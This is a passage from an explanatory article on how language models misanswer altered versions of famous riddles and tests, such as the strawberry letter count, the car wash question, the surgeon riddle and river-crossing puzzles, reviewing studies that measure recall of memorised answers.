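Earlier tests of GPT-Live-1 count against the explanation that "three" again came from "strawberry". Dellinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* that Husk asked the model the same question on 8 July, the day OpenAI released it, and it answered two. Dellinger also mentions a clip from the next day in which the model stumbled over the r's in "strawberry". A model that cannot reliably answer "three" to the famous question is unlikely to carry that answer over to a different one. However, OpenAI may have changed the model between July and September, and each clip records only one conversation.

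Neither the "blueberry" error nor the "seventeen" error proves that a model was recalling a memorised answer. The case for recall is stronger with "blueberry", because GPT-5 Chat always correctly answered "three" to the almost identical question about "strawberry". "Seventeen" has much less in common with "strawberry", and the wrong answer differed between the two clips.

In another of Husk's clips, the answer "three" has a more obvious source. Upworthy's *Comedian Husk asks his AI tutor how many ‘E’s are in ‘seventeen.’* describes an AI tutor that spells the word S-E-V-E-E-N, which does have three e's. The tutor first rejects Husk's correct spelling and later gives it itself, but still answers three. It had counted the e's in its misspelling correctly and didn't recount when the spelling changed.

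## The strawberry fix announced in April 2026 and the cranberry test

On 28 April 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT account on X posted "at long last" with correct answers to two questions that chatbots were famous for getting wrong. One was the strawberry question. The other asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and the answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Users soon found that ChatGPT could still fail on "cranberry", which also has three r's. TechRadar (2026) describes a reply to the post in which a user showed ChatGPT counting only one r. The reporter then tried both words with GPT-5.5 in his own ChatGPT, which correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry". When he questioned the second answer, ChatGPT replied that it had made a counting error.

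GPT-5 Chat had passed the strawberry test in all of Woolf's runs, but GPT-5.2 later failed it, according to Dataconomy. The announced fix may therefore have restored an ability that some earlier versions had.

### Why the cranberry error isn't recall

The memorised answer to the strawberry question, "three", is also correct for "cranberry", so a model that reused it would have been right by luck. ChatGPT answered one and two, which means it wasn't repeating the memorised answer. Silent spelling correction can't explain the error either, because the user had spelt the word correctly.

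ChatGPT might have recalled "two", the old wrong answer that many web pages about "strawberry" quote. But "strawberry" should prompt that answer most readily, and ChatGPT answered three for that word. Later training might have corrected the answer for "strawberry" but not for other berries. This is conjecture, and it doesn't explain the reply of "one".

A narrow fix fits the results better, because it would leave ChatGPT as likely as before to miscount the letters in other words. But the evidence is thin. A model that independently got each word right 70% of the time would get "strawberry" right and "cranberry" wrong in 21% of paired attempts, without any special training. Users who look for failures also tend to post the failures rather than the correct replies.

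The two wrong counts may have come from different models. TechRadar's reporter used GPT-5.5, but the article doesn't identify the model in the user's screenshot. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) dates the update of ChatGPT's default model to 5 May, a week after the post, and compares the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant. That fits what the blogger smileplease saw on 4 May, when ChatGPT identified itself as GPT-5.3.

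The cranberry replies are also slight evidence against the recall explanation for "blueberry". If training had taught ChatGPT to answer "three" whenever someone asks about a letter in a berry's name, it should have got "cranberry" right. However, the two errors were eight months and several model versions apart.

### Whether OpenAI hard-coded the answer

TechRadar inferred from the cranberry failure that OpenAI may have "hard-coded" the solution for specific cases. Hard-coding could mean that software outside the model detects the strawberry question and returns a stored reply. It could also mean that OpenAI trained the model on that question until it reliably answered three, or put the answer in the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. Any of these could produce a correct answer for "strawberry" and a wrong one for "cranberry", as could ordinary training on the many web pages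 that discuss the strawberry question.

The car wash question is some evidence against stored replies. After the announcement, TechRadar's reporter put the question to GPT-5.5, and it still recommended walking. A stored reply should have prevented this, unless he worded the question differently or the change had not yet reached his account.

OpenAI has said it considers both problems solved. TechRadar's article includes no explanation from the company of what it changed. The May announcement credits GPT-5.5 Instant with better factual accuracy, image analysis and answers to science and mathematics questions, but none of these improvements shows how ChatGPT came to count the r's in "strawberry". The hard-coding claim is therefore a plausible guess, and no one seems to have published the before-and-after counts that could test it.

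### The car wash question

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the car wash question to a Mastodon post of 15 February 2026, which showed four chat assistants all recommending walking.

Four days later the AI company Opper published a much larger test. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes how Opper put the question to each model without any other instructions and required a choice between "walk" and "drive" along with a reason. On the first attempt 42 of the 53 models chose to walk. Opper then asked every model ten more times:

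| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

People sometimes get this question wrong too. A polling company gave 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive.

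The models often gave strange reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. In the Opper data, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed that walking makes it easy to transport the car. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on its first attempt, but only because it calculated that producing the walker's food would pollute more than the car. In the next ten runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking each time.

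After OpenAI's announcement in April, TechRadar's reporter also got mixed results from other companies' chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended walking, while Gemini and Grok pointed out that the car had to come along. Such replies depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs when its only instruction was to set out the situation and task before deciding. When the same instruction was part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in at most 6 of 20 runs. The same model can therefore give different answers in a chatbot app and when queried directly.

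### "Short distance, so walk"

The first failures can't have come from repeating a famous answer to this question, because it had been circulating for only a few days when Opper tested the models, and their training was already complete. According to Wunderlich, the models had learned a general rule that people should walk short distances and applied it without considering the purpose of the trip. The models' stated reasons, which include fuel, exercise and the trouble of parking, fit this explanation, but such reasons are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

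Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly on seven open models. They changed the distance to the car wash in steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured the model's preference as

$$s(d)=\log p(\text{walk}\mid d)-\log p(\text{drive}\mid d)$$

where $d$ is the distance. A positive value means that the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car must be at the car wash should favour driving at every distance, so $s$ should always be negative.

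Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In all seven, the curve for the car wash had much the same shape as the curve for coffee, but lower:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

The average shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. Even a shift of −2.0 divides the odds of walking by about seven, so the purpose of the trip had some effect on the models' answers, but a short distance outweighed it. Removing the distance from the question also moved every model towards driving, whereas changing the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects.

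The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout, but its curve also fell with distance. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. In Opper's test, the same model was right in only one of ten runs. Li and colleagues measured answer probabilities without letting the models reason first, which may explain the difference. For the same reason, the curves may not describe how reasoning models behave in normal use.

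Models often have the knowledge they need. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 attempts at the bare question but passed 85% when it first had to describe the situation and the task. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 other questions in which numbers distract from an obvious obstacle, such as having to carry water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of twelve models, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. Some of the models were also asked about the obstacle without the distracting task, and they could often explain it. The questions were selected because they made models fail, so the scores don't show how often the error occurs in everyday use, but they do show that it isn't limited to one famous question.

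Now that the car wash question is well known, models may have memorised the answer "drive". TechRadar's reporter got a correct answer from Grok, along with a comment that the question had become a popular test. The meme may have contributed to that answer, although Grok-4 had already passed all ten of Opper's runs in February. An altered version of the question can help show whether a model has memorised the answer or worked it out. In Li and colleagues' example, someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and should walk.

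| Question | Correct answer | "Short distance, so walk" | Memorised "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car, 50 metres away | Drive | Walk | Drive |
| Wash the car, 5 kilometres away | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Buy a gift card at the car wash, 50 metres away | Walk | Walk | Drive |
| Have new tyres fitted, across the street | Drive | Walk | Drive, if the wording is close enough |

In July 2026 Li and colleagues tested ten models on 100 pairs of everyday questions, with a small edit between the two questions in each pair that reversed the sensible choice. On questions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination, the models respected that requirement 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of question. GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did.

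When the edit had removed the requirement, the models still acted as if it applied in 12% to 39% of runs, so some of their correct answers may reflect a general preference for the cautious option. They made this mistake no more often on questions like the car wash one than on the others, so the results don't suggest that the meme had taught them to answer "drive" indiscriminately. No one seems to have published repeated runs of the original question or its altered versions for the leading models of autumn 2026.

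### Public tests as training targets

The car wash question went from a Mastodon post to OpenAI's publicity in a little over ten weeks. A public test can influence training without any cheating by the developer. Posts about the test, including those that give the correct answer, can enter the next collection of web text. Employees who see an embarrassing failure may write training examples to correct it, or add the question to the tests they use to choose between versions of a model. Repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score on a test is known as hill climbing. The score on the original question can't distinguish a real improvement from a narrow fix.

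The software developer Simon Willison has a simple way to check whether a company has trained a model for a particular prompt. He tests models with "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a format that describes a picture as text, so a language model can write one. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, published that November, Willison (2025) argued that a company that trained for this prompt would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal the training. He also quotes an OpenAI employee's denial that the company optimises its models for SVG art.

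In July 2026, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) applied the check systematically. Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations of eight animals and six vehicles three times, and another model scored the 1,008 drawings. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations.

A pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw, so Castillo also estimated how much better each company's model drew it than expected, given the difficulty of the combination and the quality of that model's other pelicans and bicycles. No model had a statistically significant advantage. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which could suggest a memorised composition, but 81% of all the drawings with bicycles also faced right.

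Willison (2026) called this excellent work and far more diligent than his own spot checks, but it does not rule out some training on the prompt. The estimates were imprecise enough that they could have missed an advantage of about half a point on the five-point scale. Since Castillo compared each company with the average of the seven, the adjusted analysis would also miss an advantage that all seven shared equally. A company that trained its model on SVG drawings in general, as Castillo says Google openly does, would improve on all 48 combinations. That would be a real gain in ability, even if the pelican's fame had prompted the training.

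Letter counting is easier to fix narrowly than drawing, because a model can memorise the one-word answer to the strawberry question, while drawing a pelican on a bicycle requires many shapes that fit together. By autumn 2026, however, Willison thought Gemini's pelicans had been great for some time, so when he tested Gemini 4 Carbon he added a newer prompt for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. Google demonstrated the model with a game in which the player explores the company's campus as a pelican on a bicycle.

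## The surgeon riddle and the river-crossing puzzle with their difficulty removed

A wrong letter count is hard to interpret because only a few numbers are plausible. Old riddles make better tests because their answers are well known and a model is unlikely to give one by accident. If someone edits a riddle so that there is nothing left to solve, and a model still gives the famous solution, the model has probably memorised that solution.

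### The surgeon who is the boy's father

In the original riddle, a father and son are in a road accident. The father dies and the son goes to hospital, where the surgeon sees him and says "he's my son". How can this be true? The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and the riddle is hard only for people who picture a surgeon as a man. The New York hospital group Mount Sinai describes it as a widely cited puzzle from the 1970s. Researchers have long used it to test language models. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on the version where the father dies.

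The altered version has no accident and no dead father. An "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son, and the user asks how this is possible. There is nothing to explain, since the question states that the surgeon is the boy's father. In a conversation dated 29 May, Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral AI, replied that the surgeon is the boy's mother and that the riddle challenges the assumption that the surgeon must be male, although the user had said that he was.

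Willison, posting as simonw (2025), gave the same question to Claude Sonnet 4 on 25 May 2025. Claude noticed that the surgeon in this version was a man, so it didn't answer "the mother". It suggested instead that the boy has two fathers, the surgeon and "the man who died in the crash". This is possible, but nothing in the question calls for a second father. Willison had mentioned neither a crash nor a death, so Claude must have taken both from the original riddle. When he asked why the surgeon couldn't just be the boy's dad, Claude agreed that he could.

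Claude had therefore avoided the memorised answer but was still treating the question as the riddle it had memorised. A second test suggests that it hadn't just overlooked the word "father". Earlier that month, Willison (2025) had published part of Claude's system prompt (its hidden instructions), including an instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before answering, in case the user had changed something. simonw added this instruction to the surgeon question. Claude quoted the whole question, called the change "an important modification", and again proposed two fathers. After some hints it suggested a grandfather, and then two different boys. It didn't recognise that there was no mystery until its fourth reply.

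### Why "the mother" is better evidence than "three"

A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberrry" may lack usable information about the letters in its tokens, but the surgeon question doesn't depend on spelling. The model receives the words "male" and "father", which any current model can use correctly in other sentences. Claude could copy them out and comment on them.

The wrong answer is also much more specific. An ordinary miscount can easily produce "three", but it is hard to see why a model that had not been trained on the surgeon riddle would say that a man described as the boy's father is his mother. Even if such a model made this mistake once in a hundred attempts, a single "mother" would multiply the odds that the model was recalling the riddle by up to a hundred.

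This reasoning applies to Le Chat's answer but less well to Claude's. "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining, and a model might invent a second father to answer it. A matched control could separate the two effects. It might describe a plumber who says he can't charge a customer because she is his sister, and also end with "How is this possible?" If a model invents hidden relatives there too, the wording is at least part of the cause. The wording wouldn't explain the crash, though, because the altered question doesn't suggest one.

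Each of these conversations is a single run, so together they are little evidence of how often the error happens. Newer versions have also replaced the models used, and apparently no one has published a run of this question on the leading models of autumn 2026.

### River crossings that nobody needs

In the classic river-crossing puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, because the first will eat the second. The solution takes seven crossings. He takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and takes the goat over again.

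In 2024 users began posting versions of the river-crossing puzzle with the difficulty removed. In one, the farmer has two chickens and a boat that holds one person and two animals, so he needs only one crossing. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* reports that models sometimes gave solutions with five crossings. When a user told GPT-4o that the farmer didn't need to cross at all, it gave a solution with nine crossings.

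The answers of five and nine crossings differ from the stock answer of seven, so the models seem to have carried over the idea of ferrying things back and forth but not the memorised solution. A model that was merely bad at planning could also have made unnecessary trips, so the numbers alone are weaker evidence of recall than the answer "the mother" to the surgeon riddle.

*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024) reduced the river-crossing puzzle to a man, a sheep and a boat that can carry both. Most models still proposed several trips, and some added steps to stop the man from eating the sheep or the sheep from eating grass. Nothing in the question suggested that anything might be eaten. That danger comes from the original puzzle, just as the crash in Claude's reply came from the original surgeon riddle.

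An example with GPT-5 is closer to the surgeon case because the model gave the complete stock solution. In Global Nerdy's *Goats, cabbages, and wolves*, the blogger told ChatGPT about a planned picnic by the river with a goat and a cabbage, said that a wolf had just arrived, and asked what to do. The blogger mentioned no boat and no wish to cross the river. ChatGPT called this a variation of the classic puzzle and listed the seven crossings.

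The blogger tried twice more in new conversations, replacing the cabbage with a chicken Caesar salad and then with a veggie burrito. For the burrito, the blogger also turned on ChatGPT's "Thinking" mode and told it to think hard. ChatGPT took 17 seconds and again gave the seven crossings. In the salad version, the food crossed before the wolf, which works equally well in the original puzzle. All three plans are terrible advice for someone on a picnic, because they involve getting into a boat with the wolf and bringing it to the same bank as the goat and the food.

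When the blogger objected that nobody had asked to cross the river, ChatGPT agreed and gave sensible advice, such as keeping the goat close and not running. So it could answer the question but had at first answered a different one. The burrito test shows that extra reasoning doesn't always prevent this mistake, although it was run only once.

### The Misguided Attention collection

cpldcpu started *Misguided Attention* on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2024. It contains slightly changed versions of famous riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments, many of them contributed by other users. Some of the changes remove the difficulty, while others reverse the correct answer or make the problem impossible. The table shows a selection.

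| Altered item | Correct answer | Usual answer to the original |
|---|---|---|
| A runaway trolley is heading for five dead people, and a lever would divert it towards one living person | Leave the lever alone | Pull the lever and save the five |
| Someone puts a dead cat in Schrödinger's box. How likely is it to be alive? | Zero | One half |
| Two ropes each burn for 60 minutes. Measure 60 minutes | Burn one rope | Light ropes at both ends |
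| Measure 6 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug | Fill the smaller jug | Pour back and forth between the jugs |
| Two doors hide cars and one hides a donkey. The host reveals a car. Which door wins the other car? | Keep the first door | Switch doors |

The last item inverts the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car. The contestant's first choice has a one in three chance of being right, and the host then opens a losing door, so switching raises the chance of winning to two in three. The inverted version has two cars and a donkey, so the first choice is right two times in three. If the host always reveals a car, switching lowers the chance of winning to one in three. According to cpldcpu, most models came up with a strategy for winning the donkey instead of a car.

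Some items test recall better than others. If a model answers that a dead cat may be alive, the error almost certainly comes from Schrödinger's version. But the Monty Hall problem confuses people too, and a model could get the altered version wrong through faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning could also explain a wrong answer to the item in which four people must cross a bridge in 17 minutes with one torch. In the original, they need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross, and 17 minutes is just enough. cpldcpu changed the 2 to a 3, which raises the minimum to 20. Recognising that the task is now impossible requires a search through the possible orders of crossing.

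A model can also recall a method and not a particular answer. In the famous birthday problem, a group of 23 people has a slightly better than even chance that at least two share a birthday. The altered item asks for the chance that at least two of 30 people do *not* share one. If every day of the year is equally likely, the two probabilities for 30 people are

$$P(\text{some two share})=1-\prod_{k=0}^{29}\left(1-\frac{k}{365}\right)\approx 0.71$$

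$$P(\text{some two do not share})=1-\left(\frac{1}{365}\right)^{29}\approx 1$$

The second is practically certain, because it fails only if all 30 people share a birthday. cpldcpu reports that most models solve the original problem instead. A model that answers 71% has failed to account for the word "not", but it has applied the original calculation to 30 people, which takes more skill than repeating the famous figure for 23.

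In the November 2024 version of the collection, cpldcpu noted that only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had solved the trolley item, and that no model had correctly answered a request to measure exactly 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug. The correct answer is that this is impossible, because filling, emptying and pouring between these jugs can only produce multiples of 6 litres. These notes are informal and now only of historical interest. By January 2025, cpldcpu was reporting steady improvement, especially since OpenAI's o1, which can correct earlier mistakes as it reasons. To track this improvement more closely, cpldcpu had begun to build a scored benchmark from some of the prompts.

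cpldcpu compares the models' mistakes to the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which people keep using a practised method on a problem that no longer needs it. The comparison is useful as a description, but it doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

### Altered medical ethics cases

Giving the stock answer to a riddle does no harm, but medicine also has textbook cases with stock answers. In July 2025 Shelly Soffer of Rabin Medical Center in Israel and colleagues at Mount Sinai published *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave several commercial models lateral-thinking puzzles and well-known ethics cases, with small changes to both.

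One of the puzzles was the surgeon riddle, altered to state that the surgeon was the boy's father. Mount Sinai reports that some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

An ethics case produced a similar error. In the classic version, a child needs a blood transfusion to survive, the parents refuse it on religious grounds, and doctors must decide whether to override them. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

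As with the surgeon riddle, the wrong answer contradicts a stated fact and matches the familiar case. Recall is therefore the most likely explanation, although a model might also have learned a broader association of religious parents and transfusions with conflict. A test with a less familiar treatment could help tell these explanations apart by showing whether the models still invent a refusal.

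Mount Sinai's announcement doesn't give error rates or name the models, which were those available by mid-2025. Its "some" and "many" are too vague to estimate how often a doctor would encounter such a mistake. The study is better evidence that the error can occur in medical questions than of how common it is.

Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, warned that a model may default to the most familiar answer and overlook critical details. His colleague Girish Nadkarni concluded that doctors should use AI to complement their expertise, not to replace it. The altered cases suggest that doctors need to be most careful when a patient's situation closely resembles a textbook case but differs in one decisive fact, because a model is then most likely to recall the textbook answer. A doctor who had just spoken to the consenting parents would immediately notice advice to override them, but a reply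 that ignored a decisive test result deep in a long record might look reasonable.

### When a question looks like a misprint

One defence of the models' answers is that people often misquote riddles and make typing errors, and a helpful reader answers the question they meant to ask. Someone who asks how a surgeon can say "he's my son" when the surgeon is the boy's father may have misquoted the riddle. A friend who knew the riddle might well reply "because she's his mother" without paying much attention to the wording.

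Even under this defence, the answer came from memory. A model can correct "strawberrry" using general knowledge of English spelling, but it can correct the altered surgeon riddle only if it already knows the original. The disagreement is about whether the recalled answer is a mistake.

Answering the original riddle is reasonable if the change looks accidental and the question makes little sense as written. For example, "the mother" would be an understandable answer if a user had typed "father" once where the riddle needs "mother", or left out a sentence about the accident. This defence is much weaker for Le Chat, because nobody types "emphatically male" and "also the boy's father" by accident. It doesn't apply to Claude at all, because Claude described the change as an important modification and still treated the question as a puzzle.

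Other altered items make sense as written, with no misprint to correct. A farmer can own two chickens and a large enough boat, and most parents consent to a transfusion that will save their child. In the transfusion case, a wrong guess about what the user meant could have serious consequences, so a model that suspected an error should ask.

One way to test the defence is to see how people read altered riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave 30 of them, not including the surgeon riddle, to nine models and, in smaller sets, to 100 people. The people got 80.5% right, and the models, without extended reasoning, got 50.7%. This shows that the questions have a sensible literal reading that most people find. But the study doesn't fairly test whether people would suspect a misprint, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew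 the riddle, and someone who has never heard the original can't mistake the new version for a misquotation of it.

A comparison between two of the models avoids this problem. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of the words in each original riddle and asked it to continue. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, so they seem to have memorised the originals about equally well. Yet Gemini answered 86% of the altered versions correctly and Claude only 35%. Memorising a riddle evidently doesn't force a model to treat an altered version as the user's misquotation.

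Even when a misprint is likely, the model can state its assumption. Le Chat could have replied that the surgeon in the question as written is the boy's father, but that the question looks like a garbled version of a riddle whose answer is "the mother". That reply would have been correct whichever question the user meant to ask.

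## Controlled experiments with altered puzzles

To measure how often models give a famous answer to an altered riddle, researchers need many altered items and the models' scores on the originals. They also need matched controls or a count of the wrong answers that match the memorised one, because models can also fail an altered question that is badly worded or harder than it looks. Three collections of altered puzzles from 2025 and 2026 are large enough to give error rates, but most lack at least one of these checks.

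### Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, started with 25 logic puzzles and wrote 149 altered versions by hand, about six per puzzle. Most of the originals came from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and collections of brain-teasers, but some were written by ChatGPT and then edited by the team. These new puzzles have no famous answer to recall, and the team doesn't report how many there were.

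One of the originals has three ants on the corners of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. Together the ants can choose in eight ways, and they avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, so

$$P(\text{collision})=1-\frac{2}{2^3}=\frac{3}{4}$$

In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They follow one another round the triangle and never meet, so the answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

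That is the memorised answer, but the item is a poor test. Ants that can only go clockwise have no direction to pick at random, so the phrase looks like a misprint. One model detected the odd wording and stated its assumption that the phrase meant "randomly pick a direction".

Another item gives a clearer sign of recall. A condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of trained shooters and a room full of lions. In the well-known version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead and their room is safe. In the altered version, they haven't eaten for three days. One model replied that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. Three days without food doesn't kill a lion, so the claim most likely came from the original riddle. However, none of the rooms in the altered version is obviously safe, so the item has no clear right answer.

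Three people graded the replies of six commercial models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 59.7% of the altered puzzles right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. GPT-4o came last with 29.5%. With 149 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

The graders accepted only replies that meant the same as the reference answer, so they rejected other plausible answers. In one item, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, which doesn't suit a hot day. The reference answer is that the dog is bald. That is a new trick, so a model that misses it may have failed to solve an unfamiliar riddle rather than recalled a memorised answer.

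Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that models are nearly perfect on the original puzzles and do worse than people on the altered ones, but their results include no scores for either claim. They also state that recall is the main source of errors, but they don't count how many wrong answers match the memorised ones. They classified the reasoning steps in 50 solutions by small open models, using labels such as "unsupported assumption" and "insufficient evidence", but none of the labels indicates whether a step came from the original puzzle.

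In one altered water-jug puzzle, a man needs four litres to escape, and one of his jugs already contains exactly four, so he needs no pours. The wrong answer was one pour. The usual jug puzzles take several pours, so "one" isn't a memorised answer, although the assumption that he has to pour something may well come from them. The scores therefore show that models often got these items wrong in 2025, but not what share of the errors were recall errors.

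### RoR-Bench

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had published a larger collection, RoR-Bench, six months earlier in *Recitation over Reasoning*. Its text part contains 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. Seventeen people collected the originals, mostly from blogs and children's puzzle collections, and changed a word or phrase in each. The altered problem had to require a different method, so changing only the numbers wasn't allowed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had the opposite rule, to keep the reasoning and change the answer, though the ant and jug puzzles don't follow it. Because RoR-Bench changes the required method, a model's error may come from applying a familiar method, even if it has never memorised the answer to that particular problem.

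In one original, a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for eight hours, with a current of 3 km/h. The question is how long the return trip takes. In the altered version, the boat spends the eight hours *drifting* downstream, so only the current moves it. The correct answers are

$$\frac{8\times(15+3)}{15-3}=12\ \text{hours}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8\times 3}{15-3}=2\ \text{hours}$$

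OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours both times. It made the same mistake when the word was "floating", but answered correctly when the question used both words. So it could use the information, but one word was not enough to make it abandon the usual calculation. Textbooks contain many boat problems with different numbers, so o1 had probably learned a method for them rather than this particular answer.

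Yan and colleagues ran each problem five times on 23 models. They tested two of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which gave 25 sets of scores. They describe the drops in score as percentages, but the figures are points on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, o1 fell from 86.1 to 29.9, which is 56 points, or 65% of its original score. The average drop was 52 points, and 18 of the 25 drops exceeded 50 points.

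The failures were also consistent. In five attempts, o1 solved 43% of the altered problems at least once. If it had a 30% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved about 83% at least once. It got the other 57% wrong all five times, so many of its mistakes were confident errors in the sense that it repeated them. But five failures in a row can also result from the model misunderstanding the question or from a wrong reference answer.

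Of the 158 altered problems, 32 have no solution. One asks the solver to find the odd ball among several using an inaccurate balance. Every model did very badly on these, with o1 recognising 13.8% as unsolvable and DeepSeek-R1 only 3.1%. These failures may have little to do with recall, because a model with the guessing habit that Kalai and colleagues describe would also fail on an impossible problem it had never seen in any form.

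But these 32 problems don't account for most of the drop. Excluding them raises o1's score on the altered problems only from 30% to 34%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 23% to 28%. On the remaining 126 pairs, o1's score must drop by at least 48 points, whatever it scored on the 32 corresponding originals.

Suspected misprints don't seem to explain much of it either. When the prompt included a guarantee that the questions contained no errors, the average score on the altered problems rose by only about five points. Yan and colleagues also translated into English an item about two cars driving away from each other, and spelled out that the eastern car drives east and the western car west. Even then, o1 failed to recognise that the cars would never meet.

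GPT-4o graded all the replies. The researchers had to tell it firmly not to question the reference answers, because it would otherwise dispute the altered problems. They do not report comparing its grades with human graders' or testing people on the same problems. Like Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, they infer recall from the drop in scores and from individual examples, without counting how many errors match the original answers.

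### The Riddle Riddle

Fascendini and colleagues, whose literal questions were used above to judge the misprint defence, report scores for people. They collected 30 riddles from the web and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

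The nine models answered each question ten times, giving 5,400 replies. They averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the literal questions. People showed the reverse pattern, scoring 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the literal questions. Every model did significantly worse on the literal questions, although the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro was small.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' replies, and its grades closely agreed with a human grader's on a sample of 240. It also labelled each reply as literal or inventive, where "inventive" meant that the model had looked for wordplay, a double meaning or some other trick. Of the models' wrong answers to the literal questions, 90.8% were inventive. People gave inventive answers to only 11.6% of these questions. People most often got real riddles wrong because they took them literally.

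The researchers had planned to accept one answer per question, but some questions turned out to have other valid answers, so their main results count those as correct too. For the altered cowboy riddle, they accepted the reply that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday, so a model that recalls the horse trick from the original riddle can still be marked correct. About 5% of the models' replies to the literal questions were both inventive and correct, so the error rate slightly understates how often models looked for a trick.

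Some of the literal questions are also strange. The expected answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly", and a reader might reasonably suspect a joke. The conditions also differed slightly between people and models. Each person answered three riddles and three literal questions in random order, so they could discover along the way that some questions had plain answers, while the models saw every question in a separate conversation. This may have made the literal questions easier for people, though it seems unlikely to account for a gap of 30 points.

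### One famous answer or the habits of a genre

A model can give an inventive answer because it recalls the answer to the original riddle, or because it has learned that questions in this style usually contain a trick and makes up a new one. Only the first is a recall error. The two are easy to tell apart for some of the literal questions. The tricks in the last column are made-up examples.

| Literal question | Literal answer | Memorised answer | New trick |
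|---|---|---|---|
| A horse tied to a post by a 5-metre rope reaches food 3 metres away. How? | The rope is long enough | The rope isn't tied to anything | The wind blew the food closer |
| Three girls share three umbrellas on a rainy walk to school and stay dry. How? | They have one each | It isn't raining | They walked through a tunnel |
| What do you call a fly with wings? | A fly | A walk | A frequent flyer |

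The memorised answers to the first two questions contradict the text, as "the mother" does in the altered surgeon riddle. Fascendini and colleagues didn't separate such answers from newly invented tricks, so their figure of 90.8% covers both. They have published their data, so someone could still count the memorised answers.

The memorisation test gives some indirect evidence of recall. The more accurately a model continued a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to answer the literal version correctly. A general habit of looking for tricks wouldn't by itself produce this pattern, because it should affect little-known riddles as much as famous ones.

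The effect was fairly small. For a model with a 50% chance of answering a literal question correctly, a continuation one standard deviation better (a typical amount of variation between continuations) lowered that chance to about 43%. The best-known riddles may also sound the most like riddles, which would make models more likely to treat the question as a trick even without recalling the answer.

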